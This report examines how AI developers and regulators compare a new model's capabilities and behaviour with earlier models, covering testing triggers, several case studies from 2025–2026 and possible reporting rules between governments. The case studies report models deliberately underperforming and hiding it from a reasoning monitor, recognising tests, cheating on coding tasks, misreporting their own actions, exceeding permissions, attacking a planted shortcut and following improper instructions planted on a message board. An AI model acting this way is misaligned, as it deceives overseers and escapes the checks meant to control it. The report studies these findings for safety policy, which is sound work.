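Rule-makers can use a fixed reference, a running total, an expiry date for references, or an absolute ceiling on danger.

| Remedy | EU Code | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Partly: a safe reference must have completed a full assessment or been on sale before 10 July 2025 | Partly: OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021 for one biology threshold, and Anthropic gives the AI models of 2023 as an example |
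| Running total | No | None known, although Anthropic reviews all its public models together every three to six months |
| Expiry date | No, but a signatory has six months to replace a reference that stops being safe | None known |
| Absolute ceiling | Partly: a signatory must find each systemic risk acceptable, but makes that judgement itself | Yes: most frameworks contain capability thresholds |

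The simplest remedy is a fixed reference. If a trigger measures gains from the last fully assessed model, no model can get 5 points ahead of that model without its own assessment, however many releases the gain is spread across. Anthropic used this method from 2024 until February 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while others continue with weaker safeguards. It also thinks that companies may be unable to sustain such a baseline without common standards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. These are serious objections to using a fixed date to decide how much risk is acceptable. They matter much less if the fixed reference only determines when to test, because an outdated reference then adds some weeks of testing.

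Some current rules have partly moved away from a fixed reference. Anthropic's test also accepts as references models whose risks it has analysed only in a system card. It publishes a system card with most major releases, so in practice each model can become the reference for the next. Its regular Risk Reports limit how long small increases can add up without being examined. OpenAI's test of whether an earlier safety report still applies has a fixed reference if staff always go back to the original report instead of its latest update.

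A running total adds up all the gains since the last full assessment. If every score is on one scale, this gives the same answer as a fixed reference. It is more useful when the old benchmarks have become too easy and no single test can measure both the oldest and the newest model. Epoch's index deals with this by inferring how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models that took overlapping sets of benchmarks.

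But if testers measure each step separately, the errors build up. In the earlier example with 500 questions, the standard error of a single gain was about 1.4 points. Over eight independent measurements, the standard error of the total gain would be 1.4 × √8, or about 4 points, which is nearly as large as the 5-point trigger. So testers should rerun the old model whenever they still can.

An expiry date is cruder but needs no measurement. If a reference expires after six months and the frontier moves at 14 points a year, a model can be about 7 points ahead of the last assessed one before a new assessment is due. When a reference expires, the developer should have to assess its newest model in full. If it could switch to a more recent reference instead, expiry would speed up the drift.

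Expiry matters less when a developer wants an exemption for a model that is similar to an old one. An older reference is probably less capable, which makes it harder for a new model to qualify by scoring no higher. But the evidence about the old model may be out of date, for instance because testers have since found better ways to bring out its abilities. The EU Code deals with this only when someone has grounds to think that the reference is no longer safe.

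An absolute ceiling limits how dangerous a model can be, whatever the size of the steps that led there. It is also closest to how other industries manage risk. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, judges each risk against them, and then reduces it until it is acceptable. A rule that only compares each model with the last one has no criterion for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging practices in frontier AI may undermine established methods of this kind.

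OpenAI used both kinds of test when it announced GPT-6 Astra. It called the model "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and also found that it met the fixed "Critical" threshold. If OpenAI had reached the same level through ten small improvements, none would have been a significant jump, but the last would still have met the threshold.

A ceiling works only if someone checks whether a model has reached it. If a developer runs this check only when a model is much better than its predecessor, a series of small improvements can take its models past the ceiling without a test. The developer should therefore measure gains from the last fully assessed model, run the full tests when the total gain reaches a set size or a set time has passed, and use the ceiling to decide what to do next.

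None of this limits the combined risk from several developers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. This would keep a company from falling behind its rivals on safety, but the baseline could still get worse if the rivals' standards slipped. Somebody would have to track the total across companies. The EU's AI Office is in the best position to try, because it receives a Model Report from every signatory. But the Code sets duties for companies and doesn't require the Office to add up their risks. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, would also be missing from the total.

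## Did these comparisons catch the capability gains of 2025 and 2026?

Outsiders can check how these comparisons worked on real models because developers publish a system card with most major releases and outside evaluators publish some of their own results. Testers caught two very large gains in hacking ability before the public could use the models. They were less successful at catching changes in how a model behaves, and some of their best evidence came from tests they had just built.

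| New model | Reference | Measure | Size of the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4 | Effective compute and time | Below fourfold and under six months | No comprehensive assessment required |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average steps completed in a 32-step attack | 22 against 16 | No general release |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking challenges solved, out of 226 | 86 against 34 | First "Critical" cyber rating and limited access |
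| GPT-6 Luna (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Four biology tests | Lower on all four | Excused from tests for the "Critical" level |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Safety tests | Worse on two | Release shelved |

### A small step: Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 about three months after Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the update met neither condition for being "notably more capable", so the company's policy required no new tests. Outsiders could roughly check the time condition from the release dates, but Anthropic published no estimate of the gain in effective compute.

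Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway. It left out trials with human participants, sessions with expert attackers and pre-release testing by governments, and relied on the outside assessments of Opus 4.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | None set |
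| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.99 times | 2.84 times | 4 times |
| Training a model to play a text-based game or similar task | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |

These scores fit Anthropic's conclusion but could not have established it. If we treat the hacking results as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 18 points worse to 29 points better. In the last row, Opus 4.1 scored a third lower than its predecessor. Anthropic attributed the lower scores to normal fluctuation, which is plausible because this test records only the best attempt. But fluctuation that large could also hide a real improvement.

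The judgement was therefore based on the rule, and the scores mainly gave some reassurance. No later finding is known to have overturned the judgement, but an error would be hard to discover because the exemption covered the expensive tests most likely to reveal one.

One of Anthropic's corrections shows why testers should rerun the reference model. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to. In August it found a mistake and changed the figure to 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%, about the same rate, but it would have seemed to cheat more than three times as often if compared with the old figure.

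### Smaller models excused by a more capable one

In September 2026 OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the family led by GPT-6 Astra. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats both as "High" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Sol against the "Critical" level, but skipped those tests for GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model from the previous generation, on all four tests for the "High" level.

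This resembles the EU Code's rule that a similarly safe model must score no higher than its reference on any benchmark. OpenAI went further and used one set of tests to justify skipping another. The "High" tests measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work, while the "Critical" tests mostly measure how well it predicts the behavior of altered proteins or viruses. A model can improve at one without improving at the other. Astra got the highest score that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, had recorded on a virology test, but on one of OpenAI's "Critical" tests it scored 0.528, compared with 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

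The exemption is still reasonable, because GPT-5.6 Sol was below the provisional "Critical" thresholds. For example, it scored 0.30 against a threshold of 0.60 on a protein test, and 0.43 against a threshold of 0.75 on a test about how viruses enter cells. To be dangerous in this way, Luna would have to be worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at troubleshooting and far better at design.

Luna may also refuse more requests than its siblings, including legitimate ones. OpenAI normally adjusts biology scores by counting refusals as correct answers. If it didn't make that adjustment for Luna, some of the model's apparent weakness may be due to refusals, which a determined user might overcome.

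Anthropic has made similar arguments about larger models. When it released Claude Opus 4.8, it concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and that catastrophic risk remained low. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor on most hacking tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used Claude Fable 5 as the reference. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general sale.

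Fable 5 is the better reference for judging what customers gain, because they could already use it. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so the relevant gain for most Opus 4.8 users was over the previous Opus model.

One model's good behaviour is also poor evidence about other models in the same family. OpenAI tested whether its models would follow improper instructions found on a simulated message board. Of the runs in which the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed in 52%, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and GPT-6 Astra and Luna in none. Sol is the middle model in the GPT-6 family but did worst, so the results of the models above and below it would not have predicted its result.

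### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

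The three finished attacks attracted the most attention, but Mythos Preview could have been responsible for all three by luck. If the two models were equally likely to finish, and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps is stronger evidence because it uses every attempt, including the failures.

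The gain was much smaller on isolated tasks. UC Today, a trade publication, reported that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of apprentice-level hacking challenges, broadly comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A developer that relied on those challenges could have called the new model an incremental improvement. AISI saw the difference because it had already built a test that requires a model to use many skills in sequence, and it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Performance was still rising at that limit, so the true gain may have been larger.

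AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test could not show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems that come first, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment.

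In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Both versions had the same name, so by mid-May the April result was out of date as a measure of what "Mythos Preview" could do.

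Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos off general sale. According to Shah, the company claimed that the model was too powerful for a general release. AISI's results supported that decision, but the institute has no power to block a release.

AISI also uses a trend as a reference for comparing models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even that faster trend. A developer planning around the November estimate would have expected capabilities to grow about 1.7-fold in six months, while the February estimate implied 2.4-fold. It was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump, so AISI could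 not use its measurements of them to predict the next gain.

### GPT-6 Astra and the first "Critical" rating

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, after testing Astra for a few days, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for that model. It had settled on "Critical" by 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
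|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The hardest challenges in that set | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Escapes from restricted software environments and similar tasks | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Irregular, a security company, ran the tests in the first three rows, and OpenAI ran the others. The gain in the first row is 23 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so it is almost certainly real. Irregular also estimated that each successful attack with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal prices per token.

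The gain, however large, could not establish that Astra met the fixed "Critical" threshold, which requires a model to attack many well-protected systems without guidance. OpenAI therefore had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

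Irregular's results were slightly different. It found serious flaws in real products with Astra's help, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may be partly because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without public internet access. It is also unclear whether two hardened targets count as "many". OpenAI could have used that doubt to choose the lower rating, but it was right not to, because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

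OpenAI retired two tests that it had used to identify the "High" level because they had become too easy for recent models. On ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%, OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a set of 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company using only its old tests would have struggled to tell how much of the gain came from memory.

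Biology had the opposite problem, an apparent jump in capability that probably wasn't real. OpenAI's adjustment for refusals raises the score of a model that refuses more, as Astra does. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% before the adjustment and 90% after it. OpenAI attributes the large jumps on some of these tests mostly to safety training. A numerical trigger based on the adjusted scores could therefore have fired because a model refused more often.

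The tests caught Astra's hacking ability before customers got the model, but after some internal work on it had gone on without meeting OpenAI's stricter security rules. OpenAI paused that work when it announced that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Developers who wait until training is nearly over to compare a model with its predecessor can still protect the public, but they will already have run the model for weeks under the old protections.

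### Changes in behaviour

Astra's capability scores could not show whether it would use its abilities without permission. OpenAI compared its behaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol's separately, partly through a test developed after the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test system, which they had no permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

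Other tests gave similar results. Astra tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning it acts more as people intend.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI later found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The tests were simulations and did not touch any real systems.

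Both findings can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each try an unauthorised attack in 40% of runs, and that the older one succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and the newer one in three quarters. The older model then completes the attack in 10% of runs and the newer one in 30%, although they are equally willing to try it. A model could even become somewhat better behaved and still do more damage. OpenAI's tests may also have covered situations close to those it had trained Astra to handle, though the company reports that it built several of the tests after training had finished.

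The online commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on routine tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The objection is fair, but the counts are still useful for the narrower question of whether a new model misbehaves less often on the work that a company's own staff give it.

Astra's better results might also partly reflect an ability to recognise tests. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.8% of runs, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI repeated the analysis for GPT-6 Sol, it removed the tasks on which any of the three models had shown such suspicion. GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, almost the same reduction as with those tasks included. This is a good check,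 but it catches only suspicions that a model writes down.

Models are also getting better at hiding deliberate underperformance. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to deliberately do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch a model that tried this covertly.

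If a future model concealed 16 points of ability, a real gain of 16 points over its predecessor would look like no gain. The experiment shows that Astra could do this when instructed to, though OpenAI has not reported any sign that it does so on its own. Still, a developer that wants to exempt a model because it scores no higher than the last one now needs some evidence that the model was not hiding its ability.

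### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI has not publicly identified.

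A comparison of capability alone could have made GPT-6.1 Astra look like an improvement. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. A model that keeps going will solve more hard problems and so score higher on many benchmarks, but it may also keep going when it should stop to ask. Mint describes OpenAI as having to choose between persistence and avoiding unauthorised behaviour, so the same change may have both raised the model's scores and caused its unauthorised behaviour.

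The comparison with the predecessor worked in this case because OpenAI compared the two models' behavior as well as their capabilities. But GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its permissions, even though GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in this respect. A model's good behavior is therefore limited evidence that its successor will behave well.

Claude Opus 5.5 may be a milder example. Anthropic rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low" and found no new worrying alignment properties in Opus 5. It appears to have rated Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, one step higher, at "low", while keeping it in the same tier for chemical and biological risk. These ratings for Opus 5.5 are less certain than the other results and are worth checking against its system card. If they are right, the chemical and biological tier alone would have shown no change. The step from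 "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret without figures, since the risk could have doubled or grown fiftyfold.

### Whether rules or people decided

The fixed rules mostly led companies to test less. Under Anthropic's policy, Opus 4.1 did not need a comprehensive assessment, and Luna was exempted from the "Critical" biology tests because of a comparison of scores. Decisions to hold back or restrict a model relied on human judgement. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too powerful to sell widely, and OpenAI's staff decided that Astra's successes against two hardened targets were enough for a "Critical" rating. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

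Written policies still affected these judgements. OpenAI's framework defined the "Critical" level before Astra existed and set out what had to follow, including safeguards for use inside the company. Without it, the experts might have agreed that Astra was a big step up and then argued about whether that mattered. They still had the harder task of deciding whether Astra met the definition, because no benchmark score corresponds to "many" hardened systems.

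These cases are also a biased sample. Companies have good reason to publicise a model they held back, while gains that every tester missed don't appear in system cards. OpenAI built its test with the planted shortcut only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the earlier comparisons could not have shown how readily GPT-5.6 Sol would take such a shortcut. Other weaknesses may also go unnoticed until they cause an incident.

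Relying on judgement makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its standards. OpenAI has not published the scores GPT-6.1 Astra needed or the scores it got. If a later version passes, outsiders will not know whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standards.

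## When should a capability gain be reported to a government or to other states?

A government that learns of a large capability gain before a model's release has time to prepare, for instance by helping software companies fix flaws that the model could exploit. Developers already have to report to authorities in the EU and several American states, but few of these duties depend on how much more capable a model is than an earlier one. Most apply when training uses a certain amount of computation, when a model is released, or when an accident happens.

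| Rule | What makes a report due | Deadline | Does a comparison between models decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks | Rarely, because computation usually decides |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | A change that materially weakens the case for accepting the risks | Before release, if the developer makes the change deliberately | Yes, with the model's own earlier state |
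| California, New York and Illinois, public reports | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | At or before deployment | Only for modified versions |
| The same states, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| The same states, incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | No |
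| EU Code, Measure 9.3 | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |

### Notices in the EU

In the EU, the first notice can fall due before anyone knows how capable a model is. The AI Act's *Article 52*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that notice can be required this early partly because companies allocate computation in advance. If a company commits 3 × 10²⁵ operations to a training run in March, the notice is due within two weeks, even if the model won't be ready until June.

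The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but the computation threshold usually decides whether a model counts as having them. The comparison can still matter if a provider argues in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because the training was inefficient and the model is far behind the most advanced ones. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 doesn't require a second notice when a notified model later improves a great deal, because the model has already met the condition for notification.

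Measure 7.6 of the EU Code covers some of those later gains. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training, new tools and more computing time per answer as changes that can require an updated Model Report. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For other changes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, then five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed version. Measure 7.5 also calls for information that could affect other companies' models, such as an architecture that materially improves on the state of the art. The AI Office could learn of later jumps in capability this way, but the developer can provide the information as late as the day of release.

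Measure 1.1 is the closest the Code comes to an early warning of a jump in capability. Each signatory must estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model above the highest risk tier "already reached by any of their existing models". The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the wording doesn't limit the comparison to released models. But signatories define the tiers themselves, and they don't have to forecast a large gain that stays within one tier.

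### Reports in the American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definition to keep covering frontier models.

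A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, even one weaker than its predecessor. Comparing a model with its predecessor matters only for modified versions. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report, so a developer that sets a high threshold for modification will publish fewer reports.

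New York and Illinois use the same trigger. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The Illinois governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. These auditors could check whether a company has followed its own definition of a substantial modification.

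Developers publish these reports when they deploy a model. Before that, an agency may hear of a gain only through the summaries of risk assessments for internal use, which large developers normally send every three months. If a company finishes an assessment the day after sending a summary, the agency could wait almost three months to learn the result.

The three state laws also limit the use of other AI models as a baseline. They exclude harmful information from "catastrophic risk" if it is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can point to a textbook that contains the same instructions but not to a rival's chatbot. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), has the same exclusion, but it also describes dangerous weapons assistance as assistance "that is not publicly available". A company could argue that help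 from a free open-weight model is publicly available, which would let it include rivals' models in the baseline.

Another Illinois bill comes closer to the comparisons that developers make. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could skip both if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The bill sensibly requires that the earlier model was properly evaluated, but it would use the comparison to excuse developers from reporting, and a company that tested its new model less would foresee fewer differences.

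### What governments have agreed to tell each other

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which refers to "SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI), and the Chinese version, which refers to AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would share or when the channel would open.

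In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported the next day that the channel was still in development. Nothing the two governments have announced would require either to report a model merely because it is much more capable than earlier ones.

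The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also tie reporting to incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system for companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

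The American state laws would be a poor basis for such a system. They mostly define a critical safety incident by death, injury or a catastrophe that has occurred, though they also count cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. An agent that quietly broke into a foreign government's website might fall outside the definition. The EU Code is broader and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

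In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to share some unpublished information with trusted bodies, including their home governments, but this created no duty between states. Neither the US–China channel nor the Seoul commitments define a notifiable gain by reference to an existing model, though some draft treaty or think-tank proposal may.

Governments have agreed to broadly similar notices in other fields. Under the International Health Regulations, a state assesses whether it must report a disease outbreak to the World Health Organization partly by judging whether the outbreak is unusual or unexpected, which means comparing it with what normally happens. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. The notice gave the planned date, launch area and area of impact without revealing the missile's design.

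### What a workable clause would have to fix

A rule for reporting capability gains has to name a reference model, and the best choice depends on who receives the report. A government can keep a company's secrets, so a company reporting to it can compare its new model with the last one it reported, even if that model was never released. Two rival states need a reference model that both can run, such as an open-weight model like GLM-5.3.

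The clause also needs a separate measure for each danger, with tasks hard enough that the reference model fails many of them. The capability gain that triggers a notice should be larger than the gains developers have used to decide when to retest, because a notice between states takes more attention than an internal test.

To account for the margin of error, the clause can work like an equivalence test and require a notice unless the tests show that the gain is small. A developer then can't avoid the notice by testing on too few tasks.

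The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) offers useful wording for a reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" that it has. The second condition stops a company from gaining time by delaying its determination. A rule about capability gains would also need a deadline for running the test, since a company that never ran it would have no facts to report.

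Someone other than the developer has to check the result. Penalties alone won't ensure accuracy, because New York's bill caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, even though it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The following clause is an illustration and not the text of any law or treaty.

An agreement between two states could require a developer to test each new model before staff outside the training team use it. The developer would test the new model and a reference model under the same conditions, on agreed tasks covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. The reference would be an open-weight model named in an annex, and the two states would review the choice every twelve months. The developer would have to notify its government within 72 hours of the results, unless they show with 95% confidence that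 the gain is below 15 percentage points in every area. The same rule would apply again at 30 and 45 points. Within seven days, that government would tell the other state which area is affected, which of the three levels applies and what safeguards are in place, but it could withhold the model's name, scores and training methods. A public testing institute in the developer's country would repeat the tests within 30 days.

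### An invented case

Suppose a company tests three successive models on 1,600 cyberattack tasks, and the named open-weight model solves 40% of them. The last column shows roughly the largest true gain that fits the data.

| Model | Status | Score | Gain over the reference | Upper bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Released | 48% | 8 points | 10 points |
| April | Internal use only | 51% | 11 points | 13 points |
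| July | Internal use only | 63% | 23 points | 25 points |

The first notice is due in July. If the company had run only 400 tasks in April, with the same scores, the upper bound would have been about 15.2 points and the company would have had to give notice then. It could have avoided that false alarm by testing more thoroughly.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor would not have triggered a notice. The two gains were 3 and 12 points, and with 1,600 tasks the upper bound on the larger gain is about 14. Only a comparison with the fixed reference model shows that the company has gained more than 15 points since the parties chose that reference.

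Suppose another government is told that a company's tests could not rule out a 15-point gain on cyberattack tasks, but did rule out a 30-point gain. It can run the reference model itself, and if that model solves 40% of the tasks, it can work out that the unnamed model probably solves less than 70% and may solve 55% or more. Without the scores, it can't tell whether the model really improved or the test had too few tasks to rule out a gain. It could use the warning to strengthen its defences, but it has also learned something about a secret model.

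### Difficulties between states

The July model's predecessor was never released. If the company's government reported a 12-point gain over it, the other government couldn't interpret the figure without the predecessor's score, and couldn't check the gain even with that score. A state could also hide a jump by choosing a strong unreleased model as the reference. If it had secretly built a model that scored 60%, it could truthfully describe the July model as a 3-point improvement.

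Naming the reference in the treaty prevents this, but a public reference falls behind the frontier. If the leading closed models are usually 20 points ahead of it, nearly all of them will pass the first level, and the notices will give governments little information. If the parties replace the reference with a newer model, gains are measured from a higher score. For example, if the new open-weight reference solves 60% of the tasks and the company's next model solves 70%, that 10-point gain might not require a notice, even though the model is more capable than the earlier one that did. The parties should therefore also set an absolute score on the test that requires a notice whatever the reference.

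If a government received too many notices, it would ignore them. In the earlier example, OpenAI released eight models within seven months, but a 5-point trigger measured from the last assessed model would have been met only twice. If six developers each sent two notices a year, a government would receive an average of one a month, which a small technical staff could examine properly. Triolo expects the incident channel to need dedicated technical staff too.

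The country in the lead would send most of the notices and reveal the most. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion, reported by VOA, that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Even a vague notice may encourage a rival to spend more on reaching the same gain, because it suggests the gain is possible. Triolo thinks an incident channel could last through periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. The same would be true of notices about gains.

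Military models would be even harder to include. The American state laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, and a treaty limited to commercial developers would miss some of the models that a rival state most wants to know about.

### The case for and against

The best argument for reporting capability gains is that governments could learn of them while the model is still inside the company, whereas an incident report comes after a model has done something wrong. They could then patch important systems before attackers get similar tools. Those sending and receiving the reports would also have to agree only on how large a gain is worth reporting, not on how much capability is dangerous.

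A large capability gain isn't necessarily dangerous. A company that starts far behind and catches up may release a model much more capable than its last one without creating any ability that the world lacked. Two governments can also agree more easily to report incidents than capability gains, because neither wants an AI agent to shut down its hospitals, while each may want its own companies to make large gains.

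The case for reporting capability gains is stronger within a country than between countries. A company can show its own government the scores of unreleased models in confidence, and a false alarm would take up a few days of officials' time. New York could probably start without a new law, since the amending bill lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements. Between rival states, leaks and the difficulty of checking reports matter more, so a channel for reporting incidents is a more realistic first step.

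The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could show whether a rule about gains is workable. Both governments could test the same open-weight model on the same harmless tasks and compare their scores. If their scores differed by 15 points, neither could trust the other's report of a 15-point gain.
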